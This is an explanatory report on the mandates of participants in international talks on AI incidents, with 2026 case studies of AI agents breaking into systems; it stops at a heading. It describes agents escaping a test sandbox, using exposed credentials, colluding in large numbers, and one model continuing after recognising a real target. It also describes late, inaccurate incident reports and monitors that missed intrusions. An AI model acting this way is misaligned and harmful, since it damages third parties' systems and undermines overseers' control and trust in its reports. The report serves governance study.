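# Who takes part in international talks on AI incidents, and what they can commit to

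## What a mandate is, and who can decide what in an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended action causes or threatens serious harm. Some incidents cross borders, because the company that built the system, the servers it runs on and the people it harms can be under three different governments. In 2026, for example, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was late in notifying Australia that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) had entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cross-border incidents require companies, regulators, diplomats and technical experts to act together. Each participant in their talks has a mandate, which is the authority to commit the body they represent, up to some limit. What the talks can achieve depends a good deal on whether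 the participants' mandates cover the decisions at hand.

An invented case shows how many decisions there are. A developer (a company that builds and runs advanced AI models) in California sells an agent to a shipping line. On a Friday night the agent, which has instructions to find earlier unloading slots, picks up a password that nobody gave it, enters the scheduling system of a port in Chile and starts to rewrite the queue of ships. It runs on rented servers in Ireland, which belong to a cloud operator. By midnight a second copy has got into a port in Portugal. The cranes stand still in both places. Nobody is hurt so far, and nobody in Chile knows yet whether this is an attack or a fault. Within hours somebody has to decide:

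- whether to stop the model, and whether for this one customer or for all of them;
- whether to cut off the servers in Ireland, which other customers may be using too;
- whether to share the logs (the records of what the agent did), although they may hold confidential data;
- whether to warn other ports before anyone understands how the agent got in;
- what to tell the public, and who tells it;
- who was responsible, a statement that may come back in court;
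- when the model may start again.

No single participant can settle all seven.

### Who can bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general agreement on how states make and end treaties, sets exact rules about mandates. Under Article 7, a person represents a state if they produce "full powers", a document in which the competent authority names them for the purpose, or if the states concerned evidently meant to do without one. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers need no such document for any step in concluding a treaty. Ambassadors need none to adopt the text of a treaty with the country where they are posted, and accredited delegates need none to adopt one at a conference, but adopting a text does not yet bind the state to it. Other officials, such as a minister for digital affairs or the director of an AI institute, normally need full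 powers to sign for the state.

If somebody signs without authority, the act has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state confirms it afterwards. If the signatory had the proper rank but broke a domestic rule, Article 46 lets the state escape its consent on that ground only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the breach was "manifest", meaning that any state acting normally and in good faith would have seen it. Article 47 covers private instructions. Suppose Chile tells its representative not to agree to anything that lets the model restart within a week, and she signs a treaty that allows it after two days. Chile can use her instructions to undo its consent only if it notified the other negotiating states of the restriction before she gave that consent.

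The Convention also allows provisional commitments, which are promises that bind only once a superior, board, court or parliament confirms them. A representative can sign "ad referendum", and the signature becomes a full one once the state confirms it. A treaty can also require ratification, a later act by which the state gives its consent. Even so, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime (Article 18), and negotiators can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force (Article 25).

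Little of this would apply directly on the night of the port incident. The Convention covers written treaties between states, so it doesn't cover a promise by telephone or a deal with a developer, though Article 3 leaves open whether such agreements have legal force on other grounds. Chile and the United States also couldn't commit Ireland to shutting down servers, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The rules are most useful as a list of questions about anyone who offers a promise: whom the person represents, for which acts, under what restrictions, and who still has to confirm.

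### The representative at the scene

Emergency services ask only what a representative can decide at the incident, because they need an answer in minutes. In the United States they use the incident command system, a standard method of putting fire crews, police and other agencies under one command structure. Agencies that come to help send an "agency representative". *Agency Representative*, teaching material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines this person as having delegated authority to decide matters affecting their agency's participation at the incident.

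The authority is narrow. A fire department's representative can commit and withdraw its engines, but has no say over the power company's crews. The agency delegates this authority beforehand, so the representative doesn't have to call the office about each engine. This is a form of advance authorisation, which is permission given before a crisis to take stated actions without asking again. The developer in the port case could likewise authorise its duty engineer in advance to halt any agent that has entered a system without permission. Otherwise, the engineer may have to wait for a vice-president to wake up and approve the halt, even if no other employee awake understands the problem.

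The short definition doesn't specify how much the representative may spend, or for how long. An agency has to set those limits itself, and other participants have to know them.

### Deals that fail at home

A negotiator can hold every formal power and still be unable to get an agreement accepted at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two levels. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's own side decides whether to accept it. Putnam calls this second step ratification, and uses the word for any decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs at home to take effect. Examples include a vote in the US Senate and labour unions refusing to cooperate with an austerity plan. The home side can only accept or reject the agreement, because any change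 to the text means the negotiators have to start again.

The "win-set" of a home side is the set of all Level I agreements that it would accept. A deal can succeed only if it lies in the win-sets of both sides. Suppose the port talks are only about how long the model stays off. The developer's board would approve any stoppage of up to 72 hours, and the Chilean cabinet would accept any of at least 48, so any stoppage from 48 to 72 hours is possible. If the board lowers its ceiling to 60, the range narrows to 48 to 60 hours, and the developer gains from having less freedom. If the board lowers the ceiling again, to 40, no deal is possible. Putnam's diagram shows the same pattern, in which shrinking a side's win-set improves its bargain until the two win-sets no longer overlap.

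Involuntary defection happens when a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the home side refuses to carry it out. In voluntary defection, the party could keep its word but chooses not to. In one of Putnam's examples of involuntary defection, US negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress would not ratify the change. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, by contrast, the US delegation put much effort into telling the other governments how little President Carter could promise on energy, and then persuading them that he could deliver that much. Carter eventually decontrolled oil prices, after Germany and Japan had carried out their parts of the deal.

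Putnam adds in a footnote that negotiators who knew the win-sets for certain would never propose a deal that was bound to fail. Involuntary defection therefore requires uncertainty about limits. Negotiators can reduce that uncertainty by disclosing their limits, as Article 47 encourages states to do. But a small win-set is also a bargaining advantage, so a negotiator has reason to exaggerate these limits and may later falsely blame a broken promise on a refusal at home. A written mandate or a board resolution is better evidence than the negotiator's word.

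The theory implies that the party most in need of a decision in an AI incident may have the least bargaining power. The less a home side loses without an agreement, the smaller its win-set, so Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small ones. Chile loses money for every hour that the port stands idle, while the developer and its government lose little, at least at first. The affected government (the one whose people or systems the incident harms) would then accept almost anything, and the others could press it for concessions. But the theory is a metaphor with illustrations, mostly from economic diplomacy in which ratification could take months, so it can't be used to predict how a night of crisis calls would end.

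### Information, advice, action and orders

Participants in an incident call can bring information, advice, the power to act or the power to bind others. The port's technicians have information, such as times, addresses and the password that the agent used. A government tester who has examined the model may advise that other customers are at risk, but the developer is free to ignore that advice. The developer's duty engineer, if authorised, can act by halting the agent. A regulator (a public body with legal power to demand information, issue orders or impose fines) can bind others within its jurisdiction. A foreign minister can bind the state by signing an agreement on its behalf.

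Under pressure, people easily confuse a notification with a commitment. A notification is a notice that an incident has occurred, and it commits the sender to nothing further. Governments may set up an incident channel for such notices, like the one in the US-China AI dialogue, but the contact point, the named office or person who answers it, may only have the power to pass the message on.

The table sets out what each participant can usually promise. Particular laws and contracts widen or narrow every row.

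| Participant | Can commit to | Cannot commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stopping or restricting its own model; fixing the fault; sharing its logs, within privacy law and customer contracts; notifying governments | Anything on behalf of another developer or a state; recalling copies of a model that others have already downloaded; a restart that a regulator has lawfully forbidden |
| Host government (of the country where the developer is based) | Notifying other governments; using its existing legal powers over the developer; negotiating for the state | Repairing the model; new legal duties that need a legislature's approval; the verdict of a court or independent regulator |
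| Regulator | Demanding information, issuing orders and imposing fines where its law applies | Enforcement abroad; binding its state to a treaty; releasing data that the law makes confidential |
| AI safety or security institute (a government body that tests AI models) | Testing a model to which it has access; explaining the fault; advising on a restart | Ordering a stop or a restart, in most cases; testing a model without the developer's agreement or a law that compels access |
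| Affected government | Disconnecting and protecting its own systems; warning its public; opening a criminal investigation; sharing evidence | Stopping the model at its source; obtaining logs held abroad without foreign help |
| Cloud operator | Suspending a customer's servers and preserving records, as its contracts and the law allow | Changing how the model behaves; explaining why it acted; stopping copies on other companies' machines |

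The mandates fit together worst when it comes to restarting the model. The developer can switch it back on alone unless a regulator with jurisdiction has ordered otherwise. Chile has the strongest interest in knowing that the fault is gone but cannot check. An institute might check on Chile's behalf, but institutes often get access through agreements with developers. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that Microsoft signed agreements on pre-release review on the same day with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

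In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a group that includes Chinese and British researchers recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's real control over models and permissions, access to information and ability to respond. That is a sensible starting point for deciding whom to call, but an actor that is able to respond may not have the authority to do so. The cloud operator can physically cut off the servers in ten minutes, but if its contract doesn't give it the right to, its night manager will want to consult a lawyer before acting.

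### Who must report to whom

Someone has to learn of an incident before anyone can decide what to do about it. A few laws now require developers to report incidents, but none of those described here gives a government like Chile's the right to be told.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also let members of the public report incidents, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the bill. The office or the state's attorney general may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies,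 but the text on the legal site Counsel Stack does not list foreign governments. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive them with alleged trade secrets blacked out, according to the Californian news site CalMatters (2025). The office's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

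New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state, according to a comparison of national rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have no duty under it yet.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice sets the deadlines. Zhang and colleagues list two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, with graduated deadlines for other harms. The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and a provider that does not sign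 the code must show by other means that it complies with them. Under the code, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make early reporting a little easier.

It is unclear whether the port incident would trigger any of these duties. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the definitions in SB 53 and the AI Act and found that most of them require harm to have occurred already. In California, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only once it has led to harm. The only Californian trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls. The agent in the port case deceived nobody at the developer, and no one is hurt, so California may not require a report. In Portugal, the two-day deadline depends on the disruption being "irreversible",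 and a port can restore a berth schedule from a backup, so the five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches seems more likely to apply.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), will examine whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches and hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, is quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* as saying that developers must tell the government when problems arise, though no general statute requires them to.

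President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to protect companies from the cost of varying state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress, so the state duties remain in force. However, SB 53 lets the state office accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, as the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

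China requires incident reports too, and its published emergency guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of severity. But when the World Internet Conference group looked at public information on 24 countries, it found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30 per cent of them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

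The most prominent promise by US companies in 2026 concerns their internal controls. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and to make sure that the models do not hack into or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which has to make sure that the problems they find get fixed.

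The accord's wording, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), would cover the agent in the port case rather well. But the reports it provides for go to the company's own board. None of its four layers obliges a developer to notify its host government, let alone Chile's, or to stop a model when another government asks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text allows that its steps may later become law. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that, as of early October, nothing the government had released gave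 the new task force a role in enforcing the accord.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines for these promises, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the board committees "will aim to" meet by that January date.

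Google, which rents out servers as well as building models, signed the Accord. The other two large US cloud operators, Microsoft and Amazon, did not, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting. If either company owned the servers in Ireland, it would have made no commitments under the Accord.

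## OpenAI's late notice to Australia about its agent's entry into a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up Australian health spending. OpenAI found out in August. On 10 September it told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, and two weeks later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it was the first known case of an AI agent getting into the Australian government's systems without permission.

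The damage seems to have been small. The case is useful mainly because correspondence about it is public. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had given the agent a harmless task, which was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental and not intended for release, and it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI said the model should have used published statistics, but had trouble finding them and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

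Most of the dates below come from the tabled documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Guardian Australia reported the 1 September meeting, as relayed by HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, and WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports the 22 September briefing. Albanese and most news reports date the break-in to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California.

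| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the entry by this date | OpenAI |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Marles; OpenAI does not raise the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
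| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check | A few staff at Services Australia |
| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the flaw is real; their manager alerts other technology executives | The agency's technology managers |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency | ASD |
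| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute | The centre of government |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | The same people, in more detail |
| 24 September | Albanese, who has spoken to Altman by phone, announces the breach and a taskforce | The public |

The breach went undetected for 54 days. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to notify Australia, and the notice reached the prime minister's office nine days after it arrived in a mailbox.

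### Fifty-four days without detection

OpenAI had the records of what its agent did, and Services Australia ran the server that the agent broke into, but neither noticed the break-in. OpenAI reviewed its old test runs only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and code, in July. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

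Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that Australia might never have found the breach by itself. Albanese said the government's inquiry would also examine why its security agencies had missed the intrusion.

Better monitoring could have shortened this part of the delay, but a hotline or meeting could not, because nobody yet knew about the entry. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. It now monitors models during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet without permission.

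### Twenty-nine days at OpenAI

By 12 August at the latest, OpenAI had the information and was able to share it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it waited because it was "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that staff had wanted to understand more before they spoke to the affected organisations. He also said that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its "voluntary actions", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

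A month of checking did not make OpenAI's notice accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI had some reason to check first, because a false alarm about a health system does harm. Its security team may also have had a long queue of cases, since by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about agents that had misbehaved. But a short warning in mid-August, with details to follow, would have been no less reliable than the September email, and Services Australia could have started the repair four weeks earlier.

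Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to notify Australia and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. OpenAI has more or less accepted both points. Altman acknowledged to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", and Kwon told the hearing that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

The meeting of 1 September is harder to explain. Altman met the deputy prime minister, who is also the defence minister, in person nearly three weeks after the security team had written up the case. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the case that day. If he didn't, OpenAI's problem was partly internal, because the staff who knew about it weren't the ones who met ministers.

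OpenAI had other contacts in Canberra. The company gave officials confidential advance notice that it would open an Australian office and invited the minister to comment, according to an email released by the industry department, DISR (2026). Correspondence released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet shows that in May 2025 a lobbyist sought a meeting for OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Treasury documents show that the Treasurer met the company that September. But these contacts were for business and policy, and a security engineer in San Francisco may never have heard of them.

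### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for people who find weaknesses in its websites. This was a normal choice, since security researchers usually report a flaw to whoever runs the site. But Gallagher admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, even though the agency has a security operations centre that works around the clock.

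OpenAI had also presented its news as a "security vulnerability", although it explained further down that one of its models had used the flaw to read internal files. Services Australia therefore treated the email as a vulnerability report. Its staff waited until after the weekend, tested the flaw on Monday and through the night, and confirmed it on Tuesday. This would have been a reasonable response to a report of an unexploited flaw, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion that had already happened.

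The team could repair the website, and had begun to do so before the tests were finished, but it couldn't carry out the rest of the response. A team that handles vulnerability reports can't normally call in the police, negotiate with a foreign company, decide when to tell the public or order other agencies to search their servers. It also sees only its own systems. OpenAI's agents had queried websites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Victorian health department, and no one reading a mailbox at Services Australia could be expected to connect the four cases.

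ASD, which could investigate more widely, heard about the breach on the fifth day. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office did not hear until the ninth day. Albanese had travelled to California the day before, on 18 September, to meet technology executives about online safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

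Once the news had spread, government staff worried that OpenAI would publish it before they were ready. They had some reason to, because on 16 September the company had published a new framework for disclosing cases of misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), along with reports on six cases. The framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", which may be why the Medicare case was not among the six.

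The slow response fits a 2024 finding by the national audit office, which rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", as Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported. Even so, the government's nine days were about a tenth of the 92 days between the break-in and the news reaching the prime minister's office.

### What the agent took

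OpenAI's description of the breach became more serious during September. In its first email, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created one small test file on the server. On 24 September, a spokesperson mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, looked at source code, and written files.

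The government said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the agent accessed public and non-public files, that it is not believed to have reached personal information, and that there was no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. OpenAI and the government agree that patient records were safe, and the portal held only aggregate data in any case. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the government's account relies partly on OpenAI's. Gallagher said officials had not been confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The forensic investigation that ASD is assisting could provide an independent check, but it was still under way on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

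Several points remain unsettled:

- **Credentials.** OpenAI has given two incompatible answers, and the later one is presumably right. It has not made clear what the credentials would have opened.
- **Files on the server.** Services Australia reported that the agent had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking when Albanese spoke. OpenAI later confirmed that the model wrote files, but one test file and several files of unknown purpose are different things.
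- **The other websites.** Marles described the agents' contact with them as "entirely normal", as Information Age reported. By OpenAI's later account, agents used an exposed access key to query the Victorian system, and tried without success to get around access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.
- **How serious it was.** Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, saw "a significant escalation in seriousness" over earlier incidents, according to the Cyprus Mail.

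Marles and Chiodo may both be right, since Marles was talking about the data and Chiodo was talking about an agent that was asked about skin cream and broke into a government system to find the answer.

### What Australia could demand

No Australian law seems to have required OpenAI to report the breach. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia has no federal oversight of AI models. The government is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI has told parliament it would welcome this.

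Australia could act freely on its own systems, and it closed the portal and moved the data to a better-protected site. It could also open a criminal investigation, since its law prohibits computer intrusions, and Albanese sought urgent advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police. Chiodo argued that governments should consider enforcing such laws before they write new ones. But a prosecution might be awkward, because Marles stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

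Altman declined to appear before Parliament's inquiry and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon had the authority to make commitments, and he promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. He was less sure of the facts, and when asked whether staff had used AI to write the email to Services Australia, he said that he didn't think so but would check. Guardian Australia then reported that the legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the email, which people reviewed before sending.

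Australia had one advantage that Chile lacked in the port case. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney and hopes for more, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. That may have done more than any statute to prompt Kwon's trip. But the Australian government also wants the investment, which limits how hard it can push OpenAI.

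The US government, as OpenAI's host government, has no reported part in this case. OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia, and Albanese dealt directly with Altman. AI agents had also got into sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Albanese did not know about those cases when he announced the Australian one, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. OpenAI can reach the US government quickly when it wants to. On 5 December, it and Anthropic said they had immediately told US authorities about weaknesses their models had found in internet encryption, as Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν* reported.

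### What a named contact point would have changed

If Australia had given every large developer the telephone number of a duty officer for AI incidents, perhaps in the office of the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the 54 days before detection would have been no shorter. OpenAI might have given notice a little sooner than 29 days after detection, if only because its security team would have known whom to call. But the company was waiting until it understood the facts, and developers would still have had no rule on how much they must know before calling.

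A duty officer would have helped mainly by speeding up the response inside the government, more than by giving OpenAI a better address. The neglected mailbox accounted for a day and a half of the nine-day delay, and the rest passed after staff at the right agency had read the email. On the first morning, while Services Australia was still testing the flaw, the officer could have told ASD and the prime minister's office and asked the other agencies and the two states to check their servers. The officer could also have accepted OpenAI's offer, made in that first email, to brief the security team and provide evidence. The briefing that finally satisfied officials took place 12 days later.

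The officer at the contact point needs advance authorisation to pass on an unconfirmed report and to call in other agencies. Without it, the officer can only receive messages. Even a well-prepared officer could not have made OpenAI hand over its logs.

A later case suggests that prompt notice depends heavily on the developer's own policy. Around the start of October, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. No new reporting law had come into force since the Medicare case, but the company had decided to notify first and investigate afterwards, and had set up a local taskforce. It was also about to face a parliamentary inquiry, so this one notice is weak evidence of how quickly it would report under less scrutiny.

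An Australian government taskforce is supposed to work out longer-term arrangements. The *Terms of Reference*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) on 24 September, asks it to recommend what AI companies must report and to whom, how reports should be escalated within government, and whether existing offences and penalties are adequate. None of its findings appear to be public as of early December, though the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. PM&C leads the review together with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. New South Wales and Victoria, whose systems OpenAI's agents also queried, are not among the bodies named.

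## Regulators acting alone in Brussels and Washington

Two authorities had stronger legal powers over AI developers in 2026 than Australia had in the Medicare case. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, can demand documents from developers and fine them. It used its powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, about agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. The US Commerce Department can restrict what American companies export, and it used this power to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Foreign partners who relied on one of the models had no say in the decision.

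### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment that was supposed to have no open internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, and used it to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its servers, with passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online and through flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which draws on an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI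 had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an AI agent system had attacked it. The company said it did not know whose system it was and had informed law enforcement. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and so blocked the work. It then used a freely available model on its own machines.

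The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not work out that OpenAI was responsible until 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An alert on 19 July had led OpenAI's security staff to files that its agents had stored on an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

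OpenAI could have acted earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up odd traffic. The on-call staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package software. The responders took the software offline and closed some of the gaps. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got onto the internet again the next day. Giving the on-call staff more authority would probably not have helped in June, because they saw no reason to use it.

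### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had gone through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on Monday 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

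Anthropic had told these agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at the firm that ran the tests had left the connection open, so they got online without breaking out of a sandbox. They mistook real companies for part of the exercise. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as more an operational failure than a model failure. That is mostly fair, though the model that reached the database recognised that the system was real and kept going.

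### Who told whom

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents privately before they told the public, officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia, by contrast, did not hear about the Medicare incident until September. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine both companies, which may have encouraged them to tell it first, but it also had an office that already dealt with them.

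The companies led the response. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and had METR and Redwood Research examine how its models had behaved. It also decided for itself how much to shut down and when, blocking the test on 20 July and stopping all training and use of the prototype model mainly responsible on 25 July. OpenAI's account of these days mentions no instruction from a government agency. Hugging Face had complained to American law enforcement, but when OpenAI came forward it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

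On this evidence, two companies can coordinate well once they know they are looking at the same event. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not need diplomats to compare credentials. But a regulator can ask questions that concern other people, such as whether OpenAI should have been running the test in that form. The companies had no reason to settle those questions and no authority to do so.

### The Commission's questions

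Until August, the Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Earlier in the year, it wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Agence Europe. But it turned down a meeting about the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the Commission's powers began in August, it would make sure it got access if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

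The powers began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists them. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can:

- demand information and documents from a provider of general-purpose models;
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require the provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk;
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

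It also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). It has few people for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff, although Fortune reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more.

By 26 August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened a panel of scientific experts that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On the panel's advice, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring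 of how people use their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or perhaps in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So nearly five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission had found no breach of the law and issued no orders.

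### Whether the AI Act covers a laboratory test

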